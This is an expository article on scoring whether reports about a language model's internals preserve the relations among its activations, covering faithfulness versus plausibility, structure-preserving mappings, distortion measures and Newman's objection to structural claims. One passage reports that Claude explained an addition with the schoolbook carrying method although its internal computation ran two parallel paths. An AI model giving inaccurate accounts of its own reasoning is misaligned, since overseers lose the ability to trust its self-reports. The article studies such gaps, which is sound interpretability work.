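# Measuring structure preservation between model internals and human-readable reports

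## What is being compared when a report is checked against a model's internals?

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms those lists step by step until it can assign a probability to each possible next word. Interpretability researchers try to describe the intermediate numbers in reports that people can read. A report may consist of similarity ratings, a diagram or prose, and may be written by the model itself or by another system. One standard for judging a report is structure preservation, which requires the relations among its items to match the relations among the internal states they stand for, even if no single state has a good name in any human language. Researchers have several ways to score this match, and the same report can do well on one and badly on another.

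### Activations, layers and items

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design in which every token position carries a running list of numbers through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call this running list the residual stream and describe each layer as adding to it. An attention component brings in information from other positions, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes what has arrived, and both write their results into the list by addition. If h(ℓ−1) is the list that enters layer ℓ, the list that leaves it is

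h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + MLP update.

An activation is the list of numbers a network holds at one layer and position while it processes an input. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) studies eight models with 28 to 42 layers and activations of 3,072 to 5,120 numbers. In one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, a single-token word produces 32 activations, one per layer, of 4,096 numbers each.

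A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. We can compute the distance between two such points even if no one can interpret any of their coordinates. The items in a comparison are the inputs the researcher gives the model to obtain these points, such as words, sentences or images. Each item produces one activation, and the items and the distances between their activations form a structure.

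Reading the coordinates one at a time is harder. Barez and colleagues report that individual neurons, the numbers that an MLP computes internally, often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to people. Researchers dispute whether the concepts are unrelated. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites Nick Cammarata's argument that such neurons often detect a single coherent pattern, and concludes that a neuron has several meanings only relative to the human vocabulary.

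### Why a report might aim at relations

Reporting on an internal state by naming it, for example as being about tigers or about refusing a request, works only where the model's categories coincide with human ones. Zhang and colleagues make this measurable by treating a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies. They compare the set for a human concept with the set of inputs that activate some unit of the model, and the mismatch consists of the inputs that belong to only one of the sets. In their illustration, one unit is active on every picture of a tiger and also on every picture of a car, so the familiar label "tiger" would be false for that unit.

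Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect mismatches even where human and machine concepts seem to overlap. Their examples include the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in an OpenAI model that tracked human sentiment labels reasonably well. They would rather give the unit's concept a new word, because "sentiment" invites readers to assume that it matches their own concept in cases nobody has checked. They also point to AlphaZero, a game-playing system. Researchers extracted chess concepts new to human players from its internals and taught them to four top grandmasters, which also shows that an unfamiliar machine concept can be learnable.

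No one knows how much of a model lies beyond human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues assume that human and machine concepts differ. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, argue formally that if a model has infinitely many possible internal states, there are more ways to divide them into two groups than there are finite descriptions, so some divisions have no description. But most of those divisions are arbitrary and no model uses them, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge. Whether trained models rely on distinctions without a human counterpart remains an empirical question. The existing evidence is also skewed toward human concepts, because many methods start with a human label and search for it inside the model, which makes them unlikely to find anything else.

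Pierucci and colleagues separate designation from interpretation, which is the more useful part of their paper for designing reports. A researcher can designate internal states by their coordinates, or by the procedure that finds them, and compare them without being able to say what they mean. Their example is smell, for which many languages have few words. The Principal Odor Map, a space that a neural network learned from molecules, preserves perceptual relationships among odours, and people can use it to compare two molecules before anyone has named its dimensions. Similarly, an English speaker has one basic word for blue where Russian has two, for lighter and darker shades, but can still see that two of three blue samples are closer to each other than to the third.

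A report can also name concepts correctly but get the relations between them wrong. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) study cases in which a concept missing from the human list creates relationships among the listed concepts that no arrangement of the existing categories can accommodate. They detected such contradictions in language and image models. Naming every listed concept correctly would not reveal these contradictions, but reporting the relations between the concepts could. It is less clear how much a pattern of relations conveys by itself, because almost anything may fit the pattern if the relations can be chosen freely enough.

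### Faithful and plausible reports

A report can be true of a model's internals or convincing to a reader, and neither property guarantees the other. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) calls the first property faithfulness and the second plausibility, and illustrates the difference with two extreme cases. A copy of all the model's weights, the fixed numbers that training produced, would be a perfectly faithful explanation that convinces nobody. If one instead asked readers how they would decide the case and presented their answer as an account of the model, they would find it entirely plausible even though it had nothing to do with the model.

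Real reports can come close to the second extreme. When Anthropic researchers traced how the model Claude adds 36 and 59, they found two parallel paths, one that approximates the sum and one that determines its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the standard method taught in school, carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance. The report gives the correct sum but gets the organisation of the steps wrong, because carrying goes column by column and the model ran two computations side by side.

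Readers cannot detect errors of this kind from the text alone because, as Lyu and colleagues note, an odd-sounding report may be false or may accurately describe a model that works oddly. Lyu and colleagues therefore endorse a rule that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring its faithfulness, because people who could tell whether it was faithful would not have needed the explanation. Measuring faithfulness instead requires some comparison with the internals. They also found no agreed formal definition of faithfulness; researchers tend to define it through whichever test they run.

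Their survey concerns explanations of why a model made a particular prediction. A report on relations among activations often describes only what the model encodes, which can include information the model never uses. Such a report may be faithful to the geometry of the activations without explaining the model's behaviour.

### Three forms of report

Pairwise ratings need the least conversion. If a report contains a rating of how different each pair of items is, those ratings already form a dissimilarity table. Choices take more steps. Schiekiera and colleagues showed each model a cue word with sixteen other words and had it pick the two most closely related to the cue. With a vocabulary of 5,000 nouns, it took 313 trials per cue to show the cue with every other word once. The researchers entered the picks in a table with one row per cue, gave less weight to words the model picked for almost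 every cue, and compared rows by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two rows treated as vectors. Two words count as similar if the model picked mostly the same words for both, although the model never rated their overall similarity directly.

The researchers chose to treat the model's answers as a report on its internals. The prompts asked about the meanings of words, not about activations, so the idea that the answers reflect internal geometry is a hypothesis to test.

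A diagram shows its structure explicitly, as nodes joined by edges that stand for some relation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents such diagrams for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the diagram runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" together to "say Austin". Each node is a group of features, which are units that often respond to a recognisable concept, and each edge is a causal influence of one group on another. The researchers trained a more readable stand-in for the model's MLPs with 30 million features, traced the influences among the features active on the prompt, deleted the weak ones, and grouped and labelled the rest by hand. The edges therefore describe the stand-in, and the diagram is a hypothesis about Claude itself.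 Lindsey and colleagues say that the diagrams simplify a great deal, and they estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Free prose is the most flexible form and the hardest to score. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, conclude from a run of earlier studies that explanations written by language models exceed other kinds in plausibility but come with no guarantee of faithfulness. A different prompt or a different writing model can also produce a different description of the same unit. Before anyone can compare prose with activations, something has to turn it into relations or numbers:

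- A reader can extract explicit comparisons, such as "this state is closer to the second than to the third", and treat them as an ordering.
- A text-embedding model, which converts passages into lists of numbers, can represent the description of each item, and the distances among those lists then fill a dissimilarity table.
- A second language model can read the description and predict how strongly the unit will respond to each token of a new text. The score is the correlation between predicted and real values.
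- A system can try to regenerate the whole activation from the text, as do the natural language autoencoders examined in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

Each conversion adds another system between the report and the score. When OpenAI researchers applied the prediction method to GPT-2 XL in 2023, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more out of 1. A low score may reflect a poor description or a poor predictor. Feldhus and Kopf warn that a high score may partly reflect the predictor's own skill at spotting patterns.

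### A four-item example

Real activations have too many dimensions to draw, so suppose a model represents each item with only two numbers. Four items have the activations A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0), C = (4, 0) and D = (4, 2). A, B and C lie along a line, with B near A, and D is two units above C. A report rates how different the two items in each pair are.

| Pair | Distance between activations | Rating in the report |
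|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | 2 |
| CD | 2 | 3 |
| BC | 3 | 6 |
| BD | 3.61 | 5 |
| AC | 4 | 8 |
| AD | 4.47 | 9 |

The report's ratings correctly place the closest and most distant pairs, and they put the six pairs in almost the correct order. The one error is that B's activation is closer to C's (3) than to D's (3.61), but the ratings put B closer to D (5) than to C (6). Six pairs allow fifteen comparisons between distances, and the ratings are correct on the other fourteen.

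### Choices made before any score exists

Whether one error in fifteen makes this report unfaithful depends on choices the evaluator makes before counting errors: which items to compare, which layer to read, which relation to compute, which reported item corresponds to which activation, and which mappings between the two structures to permit.

Choosing the items to compare includes choosing the text around them, because a model always receives a word in some context, even an empty one. Schiekiera and colleagues extracted activations for the same nouns in four ways, including averaging over fifty natural sentences and using a single prompt that asked what the word means. Context can change the result drastically. *Context Is King* (2026) describes experiments on two model families in which a rule stated in the prompt shifted the arrangement of familiar items, such as the days of the week,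 from the order learned in training towards the order the rule imposed. The relations given in the prompt even determined whether the items formed a cycle or a tree. A report on "how the model arranges the weekdays" therefore doesn't refer to a definite arrangement unless the prompt is specified.

The choice of layer matters for a similar reason. A model with 32 layers has 32 sets of distances for the same items, so a researcher who scores a report against all of them and publishes the best result has 32 chances to get a high score by luck.

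Distance is only one way to relate items, and the four items show that the choice can greatly change the result. B and C are 3 units apart, but their cosine similarity is 1, the maximum, because they lie in the same direction from the origin. A lies at the origin, so it has no direction and its cosine similarity to any other item is undefined. Many researchers first centre the activations by subtracting their average, which here is (2.25, 0.5). This moves B to (−1.25, −0.5) and C to (1.75, −0.5), and their cosine similarity drops from 1 to about −0.79, although the distances between items stay the same. Schiekiera and colleagues centred their activations because transformer activations tend to lie in a narrow cone, where raw cosines mostly reflect the direction that all items share.

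Matching four reported items to four activations looks trivial when both sets are labeled A to D. Without labels, there are 24 possible pairings, and searching for the best one can make a bad report look better than it is.

The permitted mappings determine which differences count as errors. If the ratings had to equal the distances, all six would be wrong. If the report can use its own scale, which seems fairer, doubling the distances makes AB, BC and AC match exactly and AD nearly match (8.94 against a rating of 9). The ratings for CD and BD are still too low, at 3 instead of 4 and 5 instead of 7.21. If only the order of the pairs counts, the one remaining error is a single swap. A stricter rule might require the ratings to be possible distances themselves. This report would fail it because the ratings for AB and BD add up to 2 + 5 = 7, which is less than the direct rating of 9 for AD, and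 distances in ordinary space can't do that.

*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a claim of alignment between a model and people holds only under stated linking assumptions, because similarity scores shift with the layer, the way the model splits words into tokens and the way researchers represent a category. A claim that a report is faithful also holds only under such assumptions.

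Two questions help in judging any criterion built on such choices. Which reports does it count as faithful, and how little knowledge of the internals is enough to write a bad report that passes? For example, a deliberately weak criterion might require only that a report identify the closest pair and the most distant pair. The four-item report passes, so its mistake about C and D is treated as harmless. One in thirty random rankings of the six pairs would also pass, as would any report whose author correctly guessed the two extreme pairs from the meanings of the words without looking inside the model.

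## When does a mapping between internals and report preserve structure?

Mathematicians define structure-preserving mappings in several ways, which differ in the mistakes they allow a report to contain. All the definitions start from a structure, which Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, define as a non-empty set of objects with a list of relations on it. A relation here is only a record of which objects it relates. In one of the paper's examples, a relation holds from the first of three objects to the second, from the second to the third, and from the first to the third. Three people of different heights have this structure under "taller than", and so do three books with different prices under "more expensive than".

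The four items A to D become such a structure once someone picks a relation. Suppose two items count as close if their activations are at most 3 apart. The close pairs are AB, BC and CD, so the internals form a chain, A–B–C–D. A report can then be a diagram that links the items it describes as close.

### From homomorphism to isomorphism

Let h be a function that assigns an item in the report to every internal item. It is a homomorphism if, for all internal items x and y,

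x is close to y ⇒ h(x) has a link to h(y).

A diagram with the links AB, BC, CD and AC passes this test when each item keeps its own label. It includes all three real relations, and the definition allows the false link between A and C, which are 4 apart. A homomorphism from the internals to the report therefore ensures that the report omits no real relations, but the report can still include false ones.

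A strong homomorphism adds a condition in the other direction, that if the report links h(x) to h(y), at least one close pair of internal items must map to those two nodes. This rules out the false AC link but still allows merging. Suppose a report has only two nodes, P and Q, with a link between them. If A and C map to P, and B and D map to Q, every close pair maps to the link, so both conditions hold. The link is correct if it means only that some item in P is close to some item in Q. A reader who thought it meant that every item in P is close to every item in Q would be wrong about A and D, the most distant pair of the four. This report would fail the stricter definition in some textbooks, which requires every pair mapped to a link to be close.

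In an embedding, h must be one-to-one, so it cannot merge internal items. Two internal items must also be close exactly when the report links their counterparts. A report with the correct chain plus an invented fifth item E linked to D could still pass, because a reported item need not have an internal counterpart.

An isomorphism adds that requirement, so only a chain of exactly four items passes. The ratings introduced with the four items fail this test if each item keeps its label, because the three pairs with the lowest ratings are AB, CD and BD, which form the chain A–B–D–C. Since this is also a chain of four, pairing internal C with reported D, and internal D with reported C, gives an isomorphism. The definition requires only that some pairing works, so an evaluator who wants to test a report about named items has to fix the pairing first.

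Philosophers have argued over the similar question of what makes a representation about one thing rather than another. Andreas Bartels, in *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation*, holds that a homomorphism establishes only what something could represent, and that an intention or a causal mechanism determines what it actually represents. A critical reply, *Varieties of misrepresentation and homomorphism*, argues that homomorphism still fails to account for misrepresentation. If a report were about the internals only because a homomorphism linked the two, an inaccurate report would not be about them at all. This is less of a problem for measurement, because the prompt and the layer determine which activations a report is about, and the mapping only has to show how accurate the report is.

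### Why direction matters

A homomorphism from the report to the internals guarantees that every relation in the report is real, but not that the report is complete. A homomorphism from the internals to the report does the opposite. This is the same trade-off as precision and recall in search engine evaluation. For each direction, someone who knows nothing about the model can write a report that passes.

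If a report links every item to every item, including itself, then any function from any internals to the report is a homomorphism, because every relation inside the model has a matching link in the report. This is true even if the report is a single node linked to itself. If a report lists items but no links, then any function from the report to any internals is a homomorphism, because the report has no links to preserve.

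Forbidding self-links does not remove the problem. A graph is k-colourable if k colours are enough to colour its nodes so that no link joins two nodes of the same colour. Any such graph has a homomorphism to part or all of the complete graph on k nodes, in which every node is linked to every other node but not to itself. The mapping sends each internal item to the node for its colour. Two close items have different colours, so they land on different nodes, which the complete graph links. The chain A–B–C–D needs two colours, which is why the P–Q report passed.

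The number of colours can be small even when the internals are large. Suppose there are 5,000 words, each close to at most ten others. If we colour them one at a time, each word's neighbours use at most ten colours, so eleven colours are always enough. All 5,000 words can therefore be mapped by a homomorphism to an eleven-node diagram in which every node is linked to every other node. The resulting groups are the reverse of a sensible summary, because without self-links two close words can never share a node. A summary that puts A with B and C with D qualifies only if its nodes have self-links, meaning that members of the same group may be close.

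Requiring a homomorphism in each direction does not rule out trivial reports. The chain folds onto P–Q, and P–Q maps into the chain if P goes to A and Q to B, so the two-node report passes both tests. To rule out trivial reports, the same one-to-one mapping must work in both directions, which is the definition of an isomorphism.

### Allowing for error

Exact isomorphism is too strict for distances between activations. In the four-item example, BD is √13 times as long as AB, and because √13 is irrational, no table of whole-number ratings can be proportional to the distances. Real activations also shift slightly with the wording of a prompt, and any shift breaks an exact equality. If distances are converted into links, small shifts make no difference except near the cutoff. B and C are exactly 3 apart, which is right at the cutoff, so moving C by a thousandth could break the chain.

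Approximate definitions replace equality with a limit on error. The simplest is a bound on additive distortion. A report passes at tolerance ε if, for every pair of items,

|distance(x, y) − rating(h(x), h(y))| ≤ ε.

Distances and ratings need a common scale first, which one can get by dividing each table by its largest entry.

| Pair | Distance ÷ 4.47 | Rating ÷ 9 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
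| CD | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| BC | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| BD | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| AC | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| AD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The largest error is 0.25, for BD. Multiplicative distortion compares ratios, so it doesn't require choosing a scale. The ratings range from 1.39 times the distance (for BD) to 2.01 times (for AD), and dividing the larger ratio by the smaller gives a distortion of 1.45, where 1 would be perfect. This measure penalizes errors more heavily for items that are close together, because a small absolute error there is a large relative one.

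The Gromov–Hausdorff distance compares the shapes of two sets of points without needing to know which points correspond. It builds on the Hausdorff distance between two sets in the same space, which is the greatest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance is the smallest Hausdorff distance that can be achieved by placing both sets in a common space while preserving the distances within each set. For finite sets, an equivalent and more practical formula takes the correspondence with the smallest worst additive error and halves that error.

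On the scaled tables, the best correspondence swaps C and D, which lowers the worst error from 0.25 to 0.14. The formula halves this to give 0.07. The ratings violate the triangle inequality, so they are not true distances, and 0.07 is strictly only the formula's output. This measure suits unlabelled shapes, but it does not penalize a report for confusing two named items.

A third approach counts violated relations. One of the fifteen comparisons between pairs is wrong in the ratings. If the relations are instead the links in the chain, the same mistake removes one of the three real links and adds a false one. Unlike a worst-case bound, which depends only on the worst pair, a count includes every violated relation, but it doesn't measure how large each error is.

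None of these numbers shows how much agreement would arise anyway. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, looked for approximate matches between different domains inside language models, such as words for states of water and temperatures in degrees Celsius. They computed "moves", the differences between two items in a domain, and tested whether the pattern of similarities among water moves resembled that among temperature moves. They fixed the correspondence in advance, pairing icy water with 1 °C and boiling water with 100 °C. In one layer of gemma-2-2b-it, the rank correlation between the two patterns was 0.62, although corresponding moves pointed in nearly unrelated directions (average cosine 0.07).

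The correlation looks less impressive when compared with the results for shuffled labels. When Cowley and colleagues shuffled the labels, the correlation still averaged 0.31, because two moves that share an endpoint resemble each other under any labelling. The true pairing scored clearly higher than the shuffled ones, which rarely exceeded 0.41. But setting the tolerance to accept any correlation above 0.3 would have passed about half of the wrong pairings.

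### Change then translate, or translate then change

Homomorphisms can also preserve operations. If ∗ combines two items in one structure and · combines two in the other, the condition is f(x ∗ y) = f(x) · f(y), which means that combining and then mapping must give the same result as mapping and then combining. In a diagram, these two routes form the sides of a square, and the square is said to commute if both routes give the same result.

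In *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, An and Du (2026) built a score on this idea. They trained small transformers on commands such as "jump twice" and fitted an operator to predict the model's internal vector for a phrase from the vectors for its parts. Their score, Homomorphism Error, measures how far off those predictions are. When they added varying amounts of noise to the training data, the score accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on new combinations. Training models to reduce the error also improved their accuracy (p = 0.023).

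A low error does not by itself show that a model combines meanings systematically, though. An and Du took the vector for the whole phrase to be the average of the vectors for "jump" and "twice", and in the version they used for training, the operator receives those same two vectors. An operator that averages its inputs would therefore have zero error in any model, including one that had learned nothing about "twice". The link to accuracy still suggests that the score reflects something real.

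Kamitani (2026), in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, applied a commuting square to changes rather than combinations. The Naturality Violation Score (NVS) compares a person's brain activity with the activations of an image-recognition network. It asks whether changing an image has corresponding effects in both. The calculation has four steps:

1. A separate embedding model represents each image as a vector, and the difference between two images' vectors, Δ, describes the change from one to the other.
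2. Two fitted linear maps, Φ_B and Φ_M, predict from Δ how the brain activity and the network's activations will change.
3. A linear translator η, fitted on individual images, converts brain activity into network activations, and another, η′, does the reverse.
4. The score is the average gap between the two routes, divided by the average gap after shuffling which change goes with which.

For translation from brain to network, this gives

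NVS_η = mean ‖η(Φ_B(Δ)) − Φ_M(Δ)‖ / shuffled mean of the same gap.

The final score averages this ratio with the corresponding one for η′. A score of 0 means the square commutes exactly, and 1 means it commutes no better than it would with shuffled pairs.

The four items show why both directions are needed. If a report gives only each item's horizontal position, going from C to D changes the activation by (0, 2) but doesn't change the report. A translator from activations to the report can drop the vertical coordinate, so both routes give a change of zero. The omission shows up only in the reverse translation, because no linear translator can turn a change of zero into (0, 2).

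Kamitani first tried the score on simulated data with five independent factors: horizontal position, vertical position, scale, rotation and colour. The simulated brain retained all five, while four simulated networks retained different subsets.

| Factors in the network | NVS, position | NVS, scale, rotation and colour | NVS, all factors together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
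| Position only | 0.02 | 0.56–0.57 | 0.32 |
| Scale, rotation and colour only | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| None (random) | 0.58 | 0.58–0.59 | 0.57 |

Scoring one factor at a time showed what each network had lost. A standard measure based on the single best-matching direction in two systems was 0.99 for all three non-random networks, so it did not distinguish them. The NVS is also insensitive to constant offsets. When Kamitani shifted the simulated brain data by a different amount in each recording session, the correlation between the two systems' dissimilarity tables dropped from 1.00 to 0.29, while the NVS rose only from 0.04 to 0.06 because taking differences cancels most of the shift.

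The bottom row makes the score hard to interpret. A score of 1 is supposed to represent chance, but a network with no usable factors scored about 0.57, possibly because all the maps were fitted to the same 1,500 simulated images and picked up the same accidental patterns. That would make one direction of the square nearly commute. A value well below 1 is therefore not enough to show shared structure, and evaluators also need the score of a system known to share none.

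Kamitani used brain recordings from five people, fitted the maps on 1,200 images and tested them on all 2,450 ordered pairs of 50 other images. Changes between living and non-living things had the lowest average score, at 0.39. The other five kinds of change averaged between 0.52 and 0.72, which is around or above the random network's score in the simulation. The two settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but a separate control gives more support to the brain results. When Kamitani found the direction for each kind of change separately in the brain and in the network, without the shared embedding, the average scores were between 0.78 and 0.95.

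Scoring a written report this way would require turning it into vectors, for instance with a text-embedding model, and finding an independent description of each change. The linear maps would also miss any nonlinear structure, because they treat a change as having the same effect from every starting point. And the test only compares different inputs, whereas researchers testing for causal abstraction alter activations and observe the consequences.

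### What makes a match easier to pass

A looser tolerance lets more reports pass by chance. There are 720 ways to assign the same six ratings to the six pairs. Of these, 14 have a worst error no greater than the report's 0.25, and 52 pass at a tolerance of 0.4. The worst error also depends on the choice of scale. Stretching the scaled ratings by 16% spreads the error more evenly and reduces the worst error from 0.25 to 0.16, without changing what the report conveys about the items.

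In high-dimensional spaces, a report may meet even a strict tolerance without capturing how distances differ. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other, so the distances between random points equally far from the origin differ by only a few per cent. A report that gave every pair the same rating would therefore score nearly perfectly on additive distortion. Trained activations are not random and their distances vary more, but an evaluator should still compute the score of the equal-ratings report before setting a tolerance.

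Coarse-graining discards detail from both the internals and the report before comparing them, so the comparison may miss an error. In the four-item example, whether it does depends on how many of the closest pairs become links.

| Links drawn | In the internals | In the report | Exact match? | Chance for a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB | AB | Yes | 1 in 6 |
| 2 | AB, CD | AB, CD | Yes | 1 in 15 |
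| 3 | AB, CD, BC | AB, CD, BD | No | 1 in 20 |
| 4 | AB, CD, BC, BD | AB, CD, BC, BD | Yes | 1 in 15 |
| 5 | All but AD | All but AD | Yes | 1 in 6 |

When every item keeps its own label, the report matches exactly at four of the five cutoffs, so a researcher who chose the cutoff after seeing the results could easily present it as flawless. Merging A with B and C with D also produces an exact match, because BC and BD then become the same link between two groups. A coarse report can still be useful and true, but a match should count for less when a random choice would often match too.

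The choice of relations can matter more than either. Moisl (2023), in *Intrinsic Lexical Intentionality and the Mathematics of Homomorphism*, describes every linear transformation as a homomorphism that preserves the proportions between distances. Linear transformations preserve addition and scaling, which makes them homomorphisms of vector spaces, but in general they do not preserve distances. For example, dropping the vertical coordinate of the four items is linear but puts C and D in the same place. Moisl also used a linear method to compress images of the 26 letters, each image made of 144 numbers. A cluster analysis grouped the letters the same way when each was compressed to 50 numbers, but quite differently when each was compressed to 3. The mapping to 3 numbers is also linear, so it would pass a test of whether addition is preserved but fail the same test for distance.

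Kamitani's results also depend on this choice. With the same brains and networks, the average score across whole image changes was 0.58 when the DreamSim embedding defined the changes, 0.70 with CLIP-text and 0.85 with DINOv2. DreamSim's developers trained it on human judgements of visual similarity, whereas the CLIP-text vectors came from captions. Kamitani therefore treats the embedding as part of the scientific question.

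Even a perfect match does not determine what a relation means. Frigg and Votsis give Quine's example of "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which apply to the same animals but mean different things. Knowing which animals belong to the set does rule out some descriptions, such as "creature with a pharynx", since some flatworms have a pharynx but no heart. Similarly, a diagram of close activations might match both similarity of meaning and similarity of word frequency if the two happened to link the same words. The match rules out only relations that would have produced different links. If an evaluator may define the relation after seeing the internals, the match may rule out almost nothing, an objection the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928.

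## Does a structural match say anything if the relations may be chosen freely?

Newman was criticizing a view that the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1927) defended in *The Analysis of Matter*. Russell argued that physics describes the mathematical structure of the material world but not its intrinsic character, a position called structural realism. He held that we perceive only the effects that outside events have on us, and he assumed that different perceptions have different causes. On that assumption, if we hear notes that rise in pitch, the stimuli must also form a series, ordered by some property that corresponds to pitch. We can work out the order without knowing what the property is.

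Similarly, if nobody can interpret the individual activations in a diagram, readers learn very little from the pattern unless they know which relations it describes.

### Newman's proof

Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, pointed out that if we know only the structure of the world, we can say only that some relation gives the world that structure. This is almost no knowledge, because whatever the structure is, any collection with enough members has it under some relation.

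The proof is short. Suppose a report contains a set of items U and links some pairs of them. Let V be a set of activations with at least as many members as U, and let r be any function that assigns a different activation to each reported item. Now define a relation on V by a rule:

r(x) is related to r(y) exactly when the report links x to y.

Because r is one-to-one, each activation stands for at most one reported item, so the rule is consistent. Links and relations therefore match in both directions, so r is an isomorphism between the report and the activations paired with it. Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, gives a general version that also covers relations among three or more items.

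The only fact the proof uses about the activations is their number. In *Structural Representation Claims, Newman's Objection and the Glub Lemma*, Ketland (2013) concludes that if a structure represents the world whenever some relations in the world match it, then every structure represents the world as long as the world has enough things in it. Roy Cook remarked to Ketland that this would reduce physics to counting.

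Four activations form 16 ordered pairs, counting each activation paired with itself. A binary relation includes or omits each pair, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible relations. Once we fix which reported item stands for which activation, every four-item diagram matches exactly one of these relations.

Suppose a diagram links A to C, A to D and B to D, and labels each link "close". If "close" means that two activations are at most 3 apart, the only close pairs are A and B, B and C, and C and D. The diagram is wrong about all six pairs, because it links the three that are far apart and leaves out the three that are close. Yet it perfectly matches a different relation among the activations, that of being more than 3 apart.

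Numerical ratings are no harder to match. If any function of two activations counts as a relation, we can define one that returns 2 for A and B, 3 for C and D, and so on for every rating in the report. Requiring the relation to come from a linear map may still allow arbitrary matches. When no activation in a set is a weighted sum of the others, some linear map sends them to any positions we choose. This can hold for up to 4,096 activations if each consists of 4,096 numbers, so a linear map could make the activations of 1,000 words match 1,000 randomly placed points. Tests based on interventions have a related problem, since a theorem shows that sufficiently flexible alignment maps can align any algorithm with any network.

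### Naming the relation

Newman thought that some statements about structure have content, and that the important ones concern the structure set up by a definite relation. Closeness among the four activations is one such relation. If links have no direction and no activation links to itself, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of closeness, and a statement is more informative the more of them it rules out.

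| Statement | Patterns of closeness it allows |
|---|---|
| Some relation among the activations forms a chain of four | 64 |
| The relation "at most 3 apart" forms a chain of four | 12 |
| The relation "at most 3 apart" links AB, BC and CD and no other pair | 1 |

The first two rows of the table resemble the two readings of Newman's objection in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz, 2017). On one reading, Russell's theory replaces every non-logical term with "there is some…", and we know only how many objects there are. On the other, we know a structure up to isomorphism, which includes how the objects are related but not which object is which. Lutz considers this second kind of knowledge far from trivial, and the table supports this view, because the second statement rules out 52 of the 64 patterns. A report about named items should meet the standard of the third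 row.

Russell could not easily name the relations among unobserved events, so Newman concluded that he would have to accept direct knowledge of at least one, such as events being causally next to each other. According to Votsis, Russell conceded in a letter to Newman that it had been wrong to say we can know only structure. Historians still debate the exchange. Landini, in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the published letter is missing a crucial "not". *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* argues that Russell already had an answer to Newman, because he had held that we perceive some relations.

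Researchers who study activations are better placed than Russell, because they have the activation values and can compute any relation they define. For them, Newman's objection is mainly a reason to fix the relation before seeing the results. Ketland's remedy is to treat representation as relative to stated relations, so that the basic claim becomes "this structure represents the world relative to R₁, …, Rₙ". A faithfulness score likewise needs to be reported relative to stated relations.

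Votsis defends Russell by arguing that a result can be informative even if mathematics could have supplied it. We know from arithmetic that 133 and 123 make 256. But if we count two piles of 133 and 123 objects together and reach 256, we still learn something about the objects, and a mistake in the count could have consequences. Similarly, every structure is available in advance from set theory, but we use observation to pick out the one we attribute to a physical system.

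This reply works when the way a report was obtained fixes its relation. If a researcher measures distances and draws the chain A–B–C–D, it doesn't matter that Newman's proof could also have produced a chain. Claiming only that some relation matches is still uninformative, as Votsis agrees. The analogy with counting also depends on a fixed relation, because the two piles have only one correct total, while four activations can have any four-item structure, depending on the relation chosen.

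### Restricting the choice

An evaluator might leave the relation open but require it to be real rather than fictitious, a distinction Newman had already considered. A fictitious relation is just a list of the pairs it holds between. In Newman's example, there are four objects named a, α, β and γ, and a list pairs a with each of the other three. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" produces the same pairs and is not just a list. Similarly, "the report draws a line between them" is a real relation between two activations, and allowing it guarantees that every report matches.

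Newman also rejected restricting the relations to important ones, arguing that we cannot judge a relation's importance if we know only which objects it connects.

More recent structural realists often express a theory's structure in a Ramsey sentence, which replaces the names of unobservable properties with "there are some properties such that…". Instead of stating that a decaying radium atom makes a Geiger counter click, the sentence states that there are two properties such that anything with both makes the counter click. Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, reviews two ways to stop arbitrary lists from counting as properties here:

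- **Natural properties.** The sentence could cover only properties that mark genuine similarities in nature. But being green and being hot once seemed natural in this sense and later turned out to group together quite different physical conditions. Smithson also takes up Stathis Psillos's objection that we cannot tell which relations are natural if structure is all we have.
- **Laws.** Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi add phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" to the sentence, since an arbitrary list of pairs would not hold as a matter of law. Smithson replies that scientists have often revised their views about what is necessary. Yudell (2010) argues that the proposal needs natural properties after all.

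In *Ramsey equivalence*, Dewar (2017) argues that even a legitimate restriction would not make the Ramsey sentence a plausible statement of a theory's structural content.

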